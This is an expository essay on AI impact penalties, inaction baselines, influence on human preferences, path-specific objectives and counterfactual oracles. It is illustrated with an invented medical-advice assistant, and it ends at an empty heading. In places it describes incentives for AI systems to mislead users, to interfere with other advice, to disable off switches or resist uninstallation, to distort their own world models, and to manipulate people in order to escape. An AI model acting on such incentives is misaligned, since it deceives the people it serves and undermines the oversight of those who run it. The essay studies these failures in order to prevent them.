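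The second example is a car that has to reach the end of a straight road. Accelerating is part of the task, and after that the car keeps its speed unless the agent acts. Further on is a red light with a pedestrian crossing. The agent is penalized for the predicted collision when it accelerates. At the light, it gets no penalty for driving on, because that is the default, but it is probably penalized for braking, which deviates from the default.

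Under the initial inaction baseline, the car would still be standing at the start and the pedestrian would be alive, so the agent has a reason to brake. But that baseline also gives the agent a reason to smash the rescued vase. Krakovna argues that whether undoing an effect is good or bad depends on whether the effect was part of the task. The agent should undo the effects of opening the door, which was only a means of reaching the shop, but not the rescue of the vase, which was its task. Initial inaction creates an incentive for both kinds of undoing, while the stepwise baseline removes it for both.

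### Krakovna's repair and the replies

She proposes going back to initial inaction and letting the task reward prevent the bad kind of undoing. The agent on the conveyor belt earned its points when it lifted the vase and kept them when the vase broke. If it instead earned a point for every step the vase was intact, it would miss out on later points by smashing it. She argues that a designer can't list everything an agent should leave alone, but can reasonably describe what the task should achieve.

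If that isn't feasible, Krakovna suggests restarting the imagined inaction whenever the agent earns a reward. A newsletter summary of her argument, written by a contributor named Flo and posted in the comments by Rohin Shah, described this as using the last rewarded state as the baseline. Krakovna corrected the summary, since a fixed state would be another starting-state baseline, with the same interference problem. The designer has to run the inaction forward from the rewarded state.

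Another commenter asked whether an impact measure should also judge the baseline, since running over a pedestrian is a bad default. Krakovna replied that the baseline represents what happens by default, not what should happen, and is there to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. The same commenter suggested comparing both braking and driving on with the current state, since a death is a bigger change than a stop. Alex Turner, who developed attainable utility, liked this but warned that an agent that is running now would then be heavily penalized for letting anyone switch it off. The 2018 experiments gave mixed evidence for that worry. In a small test with an off switch, agents penalized relative to the starting state left the switch alone, while some penalized relative to initial inaction disabled it.

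Stuart Armstrong objected that the stepwise penalty is time-inconsistent, meaning that an agent would give up reward to restrict what it can do later. In his example, a robot gains by blocking its own ability to go south for a while, although it never wanted to go south. Attainable utility depends on what the agent *could* do, so removing an unused option lowers the penalty. In a follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), Armstrong argues that the problem comes from measuring impact by optimising over the agent's own possible policies, not from the stepwise baseline starting afresh at every step. The other two baselines can have the same problem. If the penalty depends only on the actual state and the comparison state, it is an ordinary reward, and the agent has no reason to restrict its later choices. He adds that the distinction is partly a matter of definition, because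 an agent could still steer itself into a state where some of its actions no longer work.

A penalty on Maya's decisions would mostly avoid this problem, because it depends on what she will do, not on what the assistant could do.

### Monday's exaggeration

These papers and posts are about robots, vases and cars. This section extends their argument to advice, which none of them tested. The numbers below are invented, like the earlier ones.

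Suppose Maya's chance of choosing surgery would be 40% if the assistant never said anything, ignoring what she might infer from its silence. On Monday the assistant overstates the danger of leaving a worn knee alone, and her chance rises to 65%. A correction on Tuesday would lower it only to 45%, because some of her fear would remain. The penalty is one point for each percentage point between her chance and the baseline.

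On Tuesday, the stepwise baseline is Maya's estimate if she hears nothing more after the exaggeration, which is 65%. The penalty is therefore 20 points for the correction and zero for silence. The initial-inaction baseline is still 40%, so the penalty is 25 points for silence and 5 for the correction. If this second penalty applies every day for ten days, starting on Monday, the total is 250 points for silence and 70 for correcting on Tuesday.

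Rollouts don't change the stepwise result. Under rollouts, the assistant loses 25 points on Monday because its message makes surgery more likely, which is a good reason not to exaggerate. But if it exaggerates by mistake and finds out on Tuesday, Monday's penalty no longer helps, and the penalty for correcting the mistake grows with its size.

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, partly because inaction then incurs no penalty, which is why Tuesday's silence is not penalized. The paper penalizes the agent only for changes for the worse. With this one-sided penalty, Maya's correction would not be penalized either. The assistant would then have no reason either to avoid correcting itself or to do it.

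A developer could reward corrections directly, say with 1.5 points for every percentage point corrected. Tuesday's correction would then earn 30 points and incur a 20-point penalty. The assistant would not gain by exaggerating on purpose and then correcting itself, since moving Maya up one percentage point and back down would incur 2 points in penalties and earn 1.5. This seems workable if somebody can tell a correction from any other message that changes Maya's mind.

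Stepwise penalties can also add up to more than the net change when an explanation takes more than one message. Suppose the assistant first describes the risks of the operation, which takes Maya from 40% to 20%, and then the benefits, which take her to 50%. Its penalty is 20 points for the first message and 30 for the second. If it had put everything into one message, the penalty would have been 10. Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem with rollouts. The prediction assumes that the agent does nothing after it jumps, so the agent can jump but can't plan its landing.

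### Undoing the truth

Now suppose that Monday's message accurately explained how people with knees like Maya's usually fare, and her chance of surgery rose from 40% to 50%. The stepwise baseline causes no problem on Tuesday, because it doesn't penalize silence and would penalize talking her out of surgery by 10 points. The initial inaction baseline penalizes leaving her at 50% by 10 points and doesn't penalize talking her back down to 40%. The assistant would therefore have an incentive to cast doubt on the accurate information it gave her on Monday.

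In both stories, the assistant can lower its initial inaction penalty by moving Maya back towards 40%. This would be honest after the exaggeration but deceptive after the accurate message.

Adding the two penalties doesn't help. After the exaggeration, Maya's distances from 40% and 65% sum to 25 points wherever she ends up between them, so the correction and silence receive the same total penalty. After the accurate message, the two penalties always sum to 10 points.

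Under Krakovna's fix, the developer would reward the assistant for every day on which Maya understands her options. If that reward is more than 10 points a day, the assistant no longer gains by misleading her. Lindner and colleagues raise three objections. First, a reward big enough to prevent the undoing may also be big enough to excuse side effects. An assistant that earns 30 points a day for an informed Maya could frighten her into reading the leaflet and still gain points overall. Second, many tasks have no clear finishing point, and it is hard to say when advice about a knee is complete. Third, an agent that keeps earning reward after the task is done has a reason to avoid being switched off, so Maya's assistant would have a reason to stop her from uninstalling it.

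Krakovna's fallback is to restart the comparison at each reward, so its effect depends on what earns the reward. If the reward is a thumbs-up from Maya, an accurate answer that she likes sets the new starting point at 50%, which is what the developer wants. But an alarming answer that she likes sets it at 65%, and the correction then incurs a 20-point penalty again.

Lindner and colleagues prefer a causal approach for tasks with a definite goal. The designer draws a graph of what causes what, protects the consequences of reaching the goal, and lets the agent undo everything else. If the goal is that Maya understands her options, the agent can undo a change of mind that comes from the exaggeration but not one that comes from understanding. This is the right distinction, but making it requires knowing why she changed her mind. Lindner and colleagues leave open how to extend the idea to tasks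 without a definite goal.

A cruder way to separate the cases is by time. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) suggests a middle course in which the agent compares its plan with inaction over a limited window. Undoing something soon afterwards is often good, as with the door, and at worst not very bad. Undoing it much later can do real harm, because other people have made decisions that rely on it. With a one-week window, Maya's assistant would have a reason to correct itself on Tuesday, but not to reopen the question in spring, after she has booked leave from work and her sister has arranged to stay with her. Within that week, though, the assistant would still gain by undoing the effect of telling her the truth.

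### The surgeon's appointment

The starting-state baseline also creates an incentive to interfere. Suppose the assistant has said nothing yet, and on Wednesday Maya sees a surgeon who has studied her scans. He explains what he found, and her chance of choosing surgery rises from 40% to 70%. The assistant is penalized 30 points for a change it didn't cause, because the baseline is Maya's state on Monday. It could avoid the penalty by persuading her to skip the appointment, or by telling her beforehand that surgeons always recommend operating. This meets the formal definition of an interference incentive, because even with no task reward the assistant does better by interfering than by doing nothing.

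Here is what each option costs on the day in the three stories.

| Situation | The assistant's option | Starting state | Initial inaction | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It exaggerated on Monday (65%) | Say nothing | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| | Correct the exaggeration (45%) | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| It told the truth on Monday (50%) | Say nothing | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| | Talk her back (40%) | 0 | 0 | 10 |
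| The surgeon is about to change her mind (70%) | Say nothing | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | Keep her from listening (40%) | 0 | 30 | 30 |

The starting-state baseline favours the wrong option in two of the three situations, and each inaction baseline does so in one. Of the inaction baselines, stepwise does less damage when the assistant rarely makes mistakes, and initial inaction does less when the assistant's mistakes are common and its true statements are hard to undermine.

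The stepwise baseline is also much easier to estimate, because it only requires randomly withholding today's reply. The initial-inaction baseline requires estimating what Maya would be like now if she had not heard from the assistant since the day she installed it, and that estimate becomes less certain every month as she changes for unrelated reasons.

### When doing nothing is dangerous

Both inaction baselines assume that doing nothing is harmless, or at least that the agent isn't responsible for the results. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent driving on a motorway will crash if it does nothing. The stepwise baseline handles this case badly, and Krakovna and colleagues had already noticed one consequence. On a winding road, where doing nothing always leads to a crash, the agent gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

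Advice can become this kind of task. Suppose Maya has had the operation and needs blood-thinning tablets for some weeks, and the assistant has taken over the reminders from her sister. If it sends no reminder on the tenth day, she misses a tablet. The stepwise baseline doesn't penalize that silence, but it does penalize a reminder for changing what she does. Initial inaction gets this right if the comparison starts before the handover, because her sister would still be reminding her. If it starts afterwards, Maya misses her tablets in the comparison case too. Lindner and colleagues give the parallel case of an agent that takes over from a human driver in a moving car.

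Several people have therefore proposed replacing the no-op with some sensible default behaviour. Krakovna and colleagues mention following the road, but say that this is hard to define without tailoring it to one task. Turner suggested in his comments training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related idea from a 2021 post by Kosoy, which uses an agent that hands every decision to a human as the reference point. Kosoy's version is for judging performance rather than measuring impact, but an assistant that passed every question to Maya's physiotherapist could also serve as a baseline. Each of these defaults has an influence of its own.

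Naiff and Goel describe ChatGPT's statement that it isn't designed for a certain kind of conversation as a no-op. This is hard to accept because people reacted to refusals and deferral messages in the experiments.

### Penalties that produce only silence

An influence penalty on its own would teach an assistant to stop warning people. *RLVP* (2026) reports a similar result with penalties for checkable violations on the way to a goal, rather than for impact. Agents trained on the penalty alone learned to do nothing, and task success fell to zero in every run. The researchers call this the "inaction trap" and recommend always keeping a reward for the outcome.

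A designer who keeps the reward must still choose the penalty's weight, *β*. The cautious method is to start with a high *β* and lower it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent may go from doing nothing to doing harm without the designer having tried a safe setting in between. The risk is greatest where small actions have large and unpredictable effects, because every action then looks like a big change.

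They suggest comparing probabilities instead of individual outcomes, so that random disturbances average out. The influence formula already does this. But Krakovna and colleagues point out a drawback. Suppose a person knocks over a vase 10% of the times they enter a room. The agent should leave the person alone on those occasions and keep the vase safe on the others. But an agent that kept the person out and broke the vase itself 10% of the time would match the average exactly. Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare the agent with what was going to happen on that particular occasion, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulation. For Maya too, the only option is to use averages over people like her.

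### Acting through others

An AI can also change the world through someone else. The review by Naiff and Goel describes a weakness in penalties that track the agent's own abilities, such as attainable utility. An agent penalized for becoming more powerful can build a second agent that has the power instead, and the penalty may barely increase. Persuading a human to act works the same way. An agent that isn't allowed to buy servers but tells an engineer to order them gains little ability of its own.

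Penalties based on the state of the world don't have this gap, because they count a change no matter who carried it out. A penalty on human decisions works this way. If the engineer would not otherwise have ordered the servers, her order counts, whether the agent spoke to her directly or had another agent do it.

The timing problem remains, though. Suppose that on Monday Maya's assistant asks the clinic's booking agent to email her about surgery every day. From Tuesday on, the stepwise comparison case includes the emails, so the assistant gets no penalty for letting them continue and is penalized for cancelling them by as much as they would have influenced her. Under initial inaction the emails would never have started, so the assistant has a reason to cancel them.

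With rollouts, the assistant receives a penalty on Monday for whatever effect it expects the emails to have. It forms that expectation using its own model of the world, and Naiff and Goel warn that an agent has an incentive to distort this model so that its impact looks small. An assistant that predicted Maya would delete the emails unread would receive no penalty for them, even if she read every one.

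## How the person would have changed without the AI

Suppose that Maya's chance of choosing surgery is 40% at the start of March and 65% at the end of May, after three months of asking the assistant about her knee. Some of that rise would have happened anyway, because the knee got worse and a friend recovered well from the same operation. Say that she would have reached 55% without the assistant. A before-and-after comparison then puts the assistant's influence at 25 points, while a comparison with her own course puts it at 10. (The numbers are again invented.)

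Natural evolution is how a person's preferences or beliefs would have changed without the AI. It applies the initial inaction baseline to what a person wants and believes, instead of to a room with a vase in it. The difference matters because Maya, unlike a vase, has opinions about what the assistant should do, and they change along with everything else about her. An assistant that tries to do what she wants could go by what she wanted in March, what she wants in May, or what she would have wanted in May if she had never used it.

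### A model in which the person changes

The formal model in Carroll, Foote and colleagues starts from this problem. Reinforcement learning normally uses one fixed reward function, a rule that gives each action a number. Their model adds the person's "cognitive state", written θ, which covers everything about her that affects how she judges the AI's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function, so Maya can give the same action different rewards in March and in May. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the outside world.

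Natural evolution in this model is the probability distribution over a person's possible paths, from the first cognitive state to the last, when the AI follows a policy of doing nothing at every step. A policy π influences the person if it leads to a different distribution:

$$P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq P(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

Here *ξ^θ* is the whole path and *π_noop* is the policy of doing nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that maximises it influences the person in this sense.

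The test is yes-or-no, so moving Maya by half a point counts as influence just as much as moving her by 25 points. It also compares whole paths, whereas the influence formula compares only the final decision. If the assistant brought Maya to 55% in early April, she would end up where she was heading anyway, but the definition would still count the change as influence. That seems right, because the change might have led her to have the operation two months earlier.

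Because θ includes beliefs, telling Maya a fact she didn't know can count as changing her reward function. Serving someone breakfast can too, because they no longer want it afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues think neither should normally count as a change in what a person wants. But existing methods for learning rewards from people's feedback mix up preferences with beliefs, appetite and biases, and the researchers doubt that anyone can fully separate these.

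Their main example has a man called Bob and two versions of him. Each day, the AI either does nothing or shows him conspiracy content. The content turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing lets him return to his ordinary self. The two versions of Bob give the AI's actions these rewards:

| The AI's action | Ordinary Bob | Conspiracy-theorist Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | −100 |
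| Show conspiracies | −100 | 100 |

Each version of Bob judges what happens on every day, including days when he is the other version. For example, ordinary Bob doesn't want the AI to show him conspiracies even if he someday comes to like them.

If the AI runs for ten days and we add up Bob's reactions as they occur, showing him conspiracies every day scores −100 on the first day and 100 on each of the other nine, for a total of 800. Doing nothing scores 100 in total. The gains from showing conspiracies make up for the first day's loss by the third day. Carroll, Foote and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning to collect clicks are close to this case, because a click reflects what the user thinks at that moment.

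The totals depend on which version of Bob we take the rewards from. The best policy over ten days, calculated from the rewards above, is as follows.

| Whose rewards count each day | If Bob starts out ordinary | If Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he is that day | Show conspiracies every day | Show them every day |
| Bob as he is at the end | Show them every day | Show them every day |
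| Bob as he was at the start | Never show them | Show them every day |
| Bob as he would have been without the AI | Never show them | Show them on the first day only |

Judging the AI by Bob's view on the last day gives it the most freedom. Even if it acts only once, showing conspiracies scores 100 against 10 for the alternative, because Bob has already changed by the time he gives his verdict. Carroll, Foote and colleagues compare this with training a chatbot on ratings that people give after reading its answers.

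If the baseline is Bob as he was on the first day, the AI prevents him from changing. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the AI keeps him one for good, though he would have recovered by the second day if left alone. A more realistic case is a therapy chatbot that learns its user's preferences at the start. If the user endorses unhealthy patterns of thought then, the chatbot will encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later. The natural evolution baseline avoids this problem because it includes the changes people would make without the AI.

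### Three ways to use natural evolution in an objective

One option is to let the person's unassisted self be the judge. The AI then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \sum_\theta P(\theta_t=\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]$$

At each step *t*, the objective considers every version of the person that might have existed by then without the AI. It averages the rewards those versions would give to what the AI is doing, weighted by how likely each version was. This is the last row of Bob's table.

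Judging the AI by the preferences a person would have had without it works for Bob but fails for Derek, an example that Carroll, Foote and colleagues adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it wouldn't make him happy. Without the AI, he would keep the ambition but never act on it. By those preferences, the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there. Once Derek is a poet, he hates it and gives the AI a reward of −10 at every step. The AI followed only preferences it hadn't influenced, and Derek still ends up wishing it hadn't made him a poet.

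A developer could instead forbid any departure from natural evolution. The AI then does whatever pleases the person most at each moment, as long as the distribution over her paths stays as it would have been without the AI. This rules out Derek's case, but it also makes doing nothing the only optimal policy in most of the examples that Carroll, Foote and colleagues consider. Maya's assistant could probably still order her a taxi to the clinic, but it couldn't explain the results of a surgical trial, since the explanation might change what she thinks of the operation.

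Their third use of the baseline allows influence under one condition. A policy is "unambiguously desirable" if every reachable version of the person prefers it to inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

*EU_θ* is the total reward that version θ expects from a policy. From the policies that pass, the developer picks one that cannot be made better for one version without making it worse for another. An AI that follows this rule may change people a great deal, as long as all the versions agree.

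The different versions of Bob don't agree. One day of conspiracy content lowers ordinary Bob's total by 110 points compared with doing nothing, so only inaction is allowed. The assistant may translate the surgeon's letter into plain words for Maya if both a frightened Maya and a confident Maya would want it to, even though the letter will change her mind about something. If the frightened Maya would rather not know, the assistant may not translate it.

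Oddly, the condition's "every reachable version" includes versions of the person that the AI could create but never will. If the assistant could turn Maya into someone who hates hospitals, that version of her could veto the letter. A more persuasive assistant could produce more versions of Maya, so it would need more of them to agree before acting. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

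All three rules also give an answer many people would dislike in a case with the same numbers as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana rates a nudge −100 and being left alone 10. A nudge would turn her into energised Diana, who rates a nudge 100 and being left alone −100. Under natural evolution Diana stays on the couch, so under all three rules the trainer leaves her alone.

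Protecting Bob from conspiracies while still nudging Diana requires a reason beyond the numbers. Carroll, Foote and colleagues conclude that the mathematical structure of a case may not determine the right behaviour. They also don't claim that nudging Diana is clearly right, since it may be paternalistic.

They also admit that inaction is hard to define in practice. In one of their examples, a recommender can only show a user ordinary news or clickbait. They treat the news as inaction because a site that ranks posts by votes, like Reddit, would show it by default, but they call this choice somewhat arbitrary. They still think the idea of an inaction policy is useful for theory, and that developers should be more careful about influence in settings where nobody can say what inaction would be. But every feed is such a setting, since it always has to show something at the top.

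### Random content as a stand-in for no AI

Two years earlier, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) had tried to quantify the natural evolution of feed users' preferences in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Their ideal was an "omniscient" user who could see and take in all the content there is and choose from it freely, so that her preferences would not depend on the few items a recommender happened to offer. Nobody can observe such a user, so they approximated this ideal with a recommender that picks items at random. A random recommender still selects what the user sees, but it does so without a strategy.

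They tested the idea on simulated users. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and items closer to that direction produce more engagement. In each round, the recommender offers a set of items and the user picks one. Her preference then moves, partly towards whatever would be convenient given the content she expects to see. The researchers deliberately made users more predictable at two points on the circle, 80° and 270°, so that a recommender could gain by moving them there. They say that not every real platform will have such spots.

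Their training objective added up three measures of engagement with equal weight. The first was engagement under the user's current preferences. The other two evaluated the same items under the preferences she started with and the preferences she would have had under the random recommender. Their experiments compared recommenders that maximise the next click with ones that use reinforcement learning to plan ahead, each with and without the two extra terms. Each figure is an average over 1,000 simulated users.

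| Recommender | Engagement | Judged by starting preferences | Judged by preferences under random content | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next click, no extra terms | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Planning ahead, no extra terms | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Next click, extra terms | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Planning ahead, extra terms | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the extra terms, the recommender that planned ahead got the most engagement by pushing nearly all users toward the same preferences. The items they clicked on then had slightly negative value, judged by the preferences they would otherwise have had. Adding the terms cut engagement from 7.49 to 5.28 but raised the combined score from 6.33 to 16.05.

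The last recommender was trained to maximise the combined score, so the rise in that score shows only that the training worked and that users' preferences stayed much closer to the two comparison cases. Whether the users were better off depends on whether those comparisons are good ones. The paper describes engagement as "slightly lower", but 5.28 is about 30% below 7.49, a loss that would matter to a company that depends on advertising.

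The experiment doesn't test natural evolution on its own either. The starting preferences accounted for 6.29 points of the improvement in the two extra terms, and the preferences under random content accounted for 5.66, so the starting-state baseline contributed slightly more. The last recommender's choices also fitted its users' original preferences (6.21) better than the preferences they had by then (5.28).

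A real platform can't observe its users' preferences directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer preferences from records of what users saw and chose, then trained and scored recommenders with that model alone. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but it overestimated the combined score of the manipulative one, the planning recommender without extra terms, at 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. For the planning recommender with extra terms, it estimated 15.15 when the true score was 15.52. A company could use such a model to choose between two recommenders, but should hesitate to use it to certify one as safe.

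### Whether random content counts as no influence

A random recommender can't steer anyone, since it ignores who the user is and what she did before. This is an advantage over most of the alternatives, and a platform can also run one.

In the simulation, users who saw random content still changed their preferences. Their preferences stayed more spread out than those of users of the trained recommenders, and drifted towards the opposite side of the circle of possible preferences from where those recommenders pushed people. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues call this drift natural, but it depends on what content exists, which somebody decided.

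Suppose Maya uses a video app with 1,000 videos about knees, 700 made by clinics that sell operations and 300 by physiotherapists. A random feed is then 70% clinic videos. Say 40% of people like Maya choose surgery without the app, 52% after a random feed and 65% with the app's recommender. The recommender's influence is 13 points relative to random content and 25 relative to no app. Now a chain of clinics uploads another 2,000 videos, so the random feed becomes 90% clinic videos and 58% of people choose surgery after watching it. If 65% of the recommender's users still choose surgery, its measured influence relative to random content drops from 13 points to 7.

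A different problem with the omniscient user is that she knows more than Maya would have known without the AI. Without the app, Maya would have talked to her physiotherapist and watched nothing, so she might have known even less about knees than the user of the random feed. Comparing Maya with someone who has seen everything replaces the question of what would have happened with the question of what a well-informed person would want. The second question may be better, but it isn't about the effect of the AI. The random feed also doesn't provide the full information that motivated the ideal, because its user still sees only a small part of what there is.

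Few people would put up with a random feed for long. Those who did might be unusual, which would make the feed's effects over months hard to measure in a field experiment.

### Removing the gain from influence

A penalty for changing people also penalizes changes that come from good advice. In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) instead let the AI change people but give it no reward for doing so.

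They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to write down what we want for it and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately. Political beliefs are one of their examples. Their method is to work out how the delicate part would develop if the AI took some default action. They then score the AI's real action as though the delicate part had developed in that way, and let everything else respond normally:

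$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,Z_{\bar a},\,a}$$

The path-specific objective is the AI's total reward when it takes action *a* now and follows policy *π* later, while the delicate part *Z* takes the values it would have had under the default action *ā*. It is called "path-specific" because, in a diagram that shows causes as arrows, it counts the effects that travel along some of the arrows and leaves out those that pass through *Z*.

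Suppose Maya's assistant gets 10 points for arranging an operation and 4 for arranging physiotherapy, because operations are easier to book. If 40% of people like her choose surgery, it averages 6.4 points. If it frightens them first and 65% choose surgery, it averages 7.9, so it has an incentive to frighten people. Under a path-specific objective, the developer scores its bookings as though 40% had chosen surgery, whatever it told them, so it averages 6.4 whether or not it frightens them.

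The objective does not penalize an honest explanation that moves Maya from 40% to 50%. Because the assistant gains nothing by moving her in either direction, it has no reason for offsetting or interference, but it also has no reason to correct its own exaggeration. The objective still allows the assistant to frighten her, though doing so gains it nothing.

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on it next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. The path-specific agent scores its options as if the person will stay in the way whatever it does, so pushing gains it nothing and it takes the long way.

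They then gave the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. Sometimes it knocked the person into the river by accident, and then it took the short route, which was now clear. The researchers consider this sensible in many cases, since the agent adapts to the world as it is without having used the person as a means to an end.

The same feature is less attractive in an adviser. If Maya's assistant exaggerates by mistake on Monday and the natural course restarts from her current state, as in their method, then on Tuesday the developer scores bookings at 65%. The assistant has no reason to make such mistakes on purpose, but it benefits from them. The stepwise inaction baseline has the same weakness.

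The method also needs a baseline, which Farquhar and colleagues call the natural distribution. They prefer to compute how the delicate part would develop under a hypothetical policy that people trust. If that isn't possible, a designer can write a rule for how the delicate part usually develops or, if it would hardly change, freeze it at its current value. For effects that unfold over more than one step, no experiment can measure the quantity the objective needs, so designers have to estimate it in a simulation and make further assumptions.

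Their second experiment simulated a news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in the topics they see, and they visit more often if they get good recommendations. Every ten steps, the simulation copies the most successful recommenders over the least successful ones, which favours any recommender that has made its users easier to predict. The path-specific versions calculate success as if users' interests had followed their natural course, but with users' actual loyalty, since there is nothing wrong with earning loyalty through good service.

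Over 100 runs, users' interests drifted less under the path-specific versions than under ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. The three ways of setting the baseline gave similar results. Using the interests users would have had under a random recommender worked best, by a small margin.

Interests still drifted, though, and did so to some extent even when recommendations were completely random, because the simulated users become more interested in whatever they see. Accurate recommenders speed up the drift by showing people the same topics again and again. Farquhar and colleagues therefore warn that removing the incentive doesn't guarantee safety. It helps only if the delicate part is also "stable", meaning that careless influence is unlikely to do harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box, which comes apart if somebody presses the right spots but survives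 being used as a mallet. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already live among many competing influences, but say that stability is hard to prove.

Their example of an unstable case is a user who is radicalised by the content she finds most interesting given her current views. A recommender with no incentive to change her views will still show it to her, because she likes it.

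Derek is another such case. Judging by natural preferences is the objective that makes him a poet, and Carroll, Foote and colleagues list the path-specific approach among the methods that resemble it. The AI has no incentive to control Derek's preferences under Farquhar's definition, because it doesn't use the change in them to get anything. It does have an incentive for influence under the definition in Carroll, Foote and colleagues, because every policy that maximises its objective changes him. The definitions differ over side effects that a system can foresee but doesn't need, and people disagree about those for human agents too.

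### Forecasts that nobody reads

A forecast can change the thing it predicts, so even an AI that only answers questions may gain by influencing people. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) call such a system an oracle. They make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that at least one of its possible answers would persuade its users to set it free, and that it wants this more than anything else. Their "counterfactual oracle" is a way to get useful answers from it even under this assumption.

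At random, with a small probability, the system erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it. An automatic checker then waits to see what happens in the world and scores the answer against it. When there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read the answer. The reward is

$$R = I_E \, S(F, o)$$

where *I_E* is 1 if the system erases the answer and 0 otherwise, *F* is the quantity in question, *o* is the oracle's answer and *S* is a proper scoring rule. Such a rule gives the best expected score to an answer that equals the true average, and minus the squared error is a common choice. The oracle can earn points only in cases where nobody reads its answer, so it gains nothing by writing an answer that manipulates readers. Its best answer is the average of *F* given that nobody reads it.

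For Maya this would be the unread-answer baseline, so the oracle would say that 47% of people like her will have surgery.

The design makes the oracle's forecasts wrong in the usual case where people do read them. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network as a counterfactual oracle to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. If nobody reads the forecast, each company makes a fixed profit. If people read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of the fixed amount plus 60% of the forecast. Take a company that would make 6. The oracle says 6, people read it, and the company makes

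$$0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$$

In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on forecasts that nobody read and stayed above zero on the published ones.

An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts could be more accurate than the counterfactual oracle, which forecasts 6. A published forecast *o* comes true when *o* = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × *o*, so *o* = 10.5. Publishing it would add 4.5 to the company's profit. The counterfactual oracle's 6 shows investors what the company is worth without a published forecast, which is the natural-evolution baseline for a company.

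Sometimes a forecast should turn out wrong because people act on it to prevent the outcome. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) describes an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% with ordinary care and 20% with extra care. If the forecast is 90%, the patients get extra care and 20 in 100 die, so the forecast is off by 70 points. A predictor that maximises the accuracy of its published forecasts will forecast 70%, which is just too low to trigger extra care. Then 90 in 100 die, but the forecast is off by only 20 points.

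A counterfactual oracle would forecast a 90% chance of death if staff give ordinary care to patients whose forecast is missing. But if staff give those patients extra care as a precaution, only 20% of them die, and the oracle learns to forecast 20%. Staff who read that forecast give ordinary care, and 90% of the patients die. So the oracle's forecasts depend on how staff treat patients who have no forecast, and good care for those patients can ruin the forecasts for everyone else.

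Giving ordinary care to the patients with blank forms also leads to more deaths. If the hospital erases 1% of the forecasts for 10,000 patients like these, 100 patients get ordinary care and 90 of them die instead of 20.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also warn against asking a second oracle when the first one's answer is erased, because the first oracle then predicts a world in which people read the second one's answer. Suppose, using the numbers from their company example, that two oracles have separate random erasures and that, whenever one forecast is erased, people read the other and react to it in the same way. The first oracle's best answer is then 4.2 plus 60% of the second's, and the second's is 4.2 plus 60% of the first's. Ignoring the rare cases where both answers are erased, the two settle at 10.5 each. This is the kind of self-fulfilling forecast that the design was meant to prevent,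 even though neither oracle was ever rewarded for a published answer.

*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) avoids real erasures by giving the oracle a model of the world in which people always see a blank screen. The oracle gives the answer that would be most accurate in that model, so no patient in the hospital would have to go without a forecast. But the real screen is never blank, so the system has no record of what people do when it is. Holtman suggests learning from times when people got an answer to an unrelated question, which told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. He notes that the problem with a second oracle remains if the people in the model can consult one.

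The idea doesn't require a reward. In *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, Armstrong (2019) argues that it also works with a plain sequence predictor, a system that only continues a series of observations. The predictor would make its prediction on the assumption that nobody will see it.

Counterfactual oracles can answer only questions that a machine can check later. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is useful only if somebody tries the treatment in the cases where the oracle's answer is erased, since otherwise there is no outcome to score. The oracle must also be unable to influence the checker.

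Hudson's proposal doesn't need any cases in which people go without a forecast. The hospital asks two or more predictors how many patients would die with extra care and how many without. A single predictor would have a reason to lie. If 90% of patients would die without extra care and 20% with it, deaths are easier to predict without it, so the predictor would claim that extra care makes things worse, and the hospital would withhold it. Hudson scores each predictor by how much more accurate it is than the average of the others. Steering the hospital towards the more predictable outcome then helps all the predictors equally, so the gain cancels out. He proves that honest forecasts are an equilibrium under this rule, meaning that no predictor can gain by being the only one to lie. The proof assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, and his experiments use a toy environment.

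## A neutral answer as the baseline

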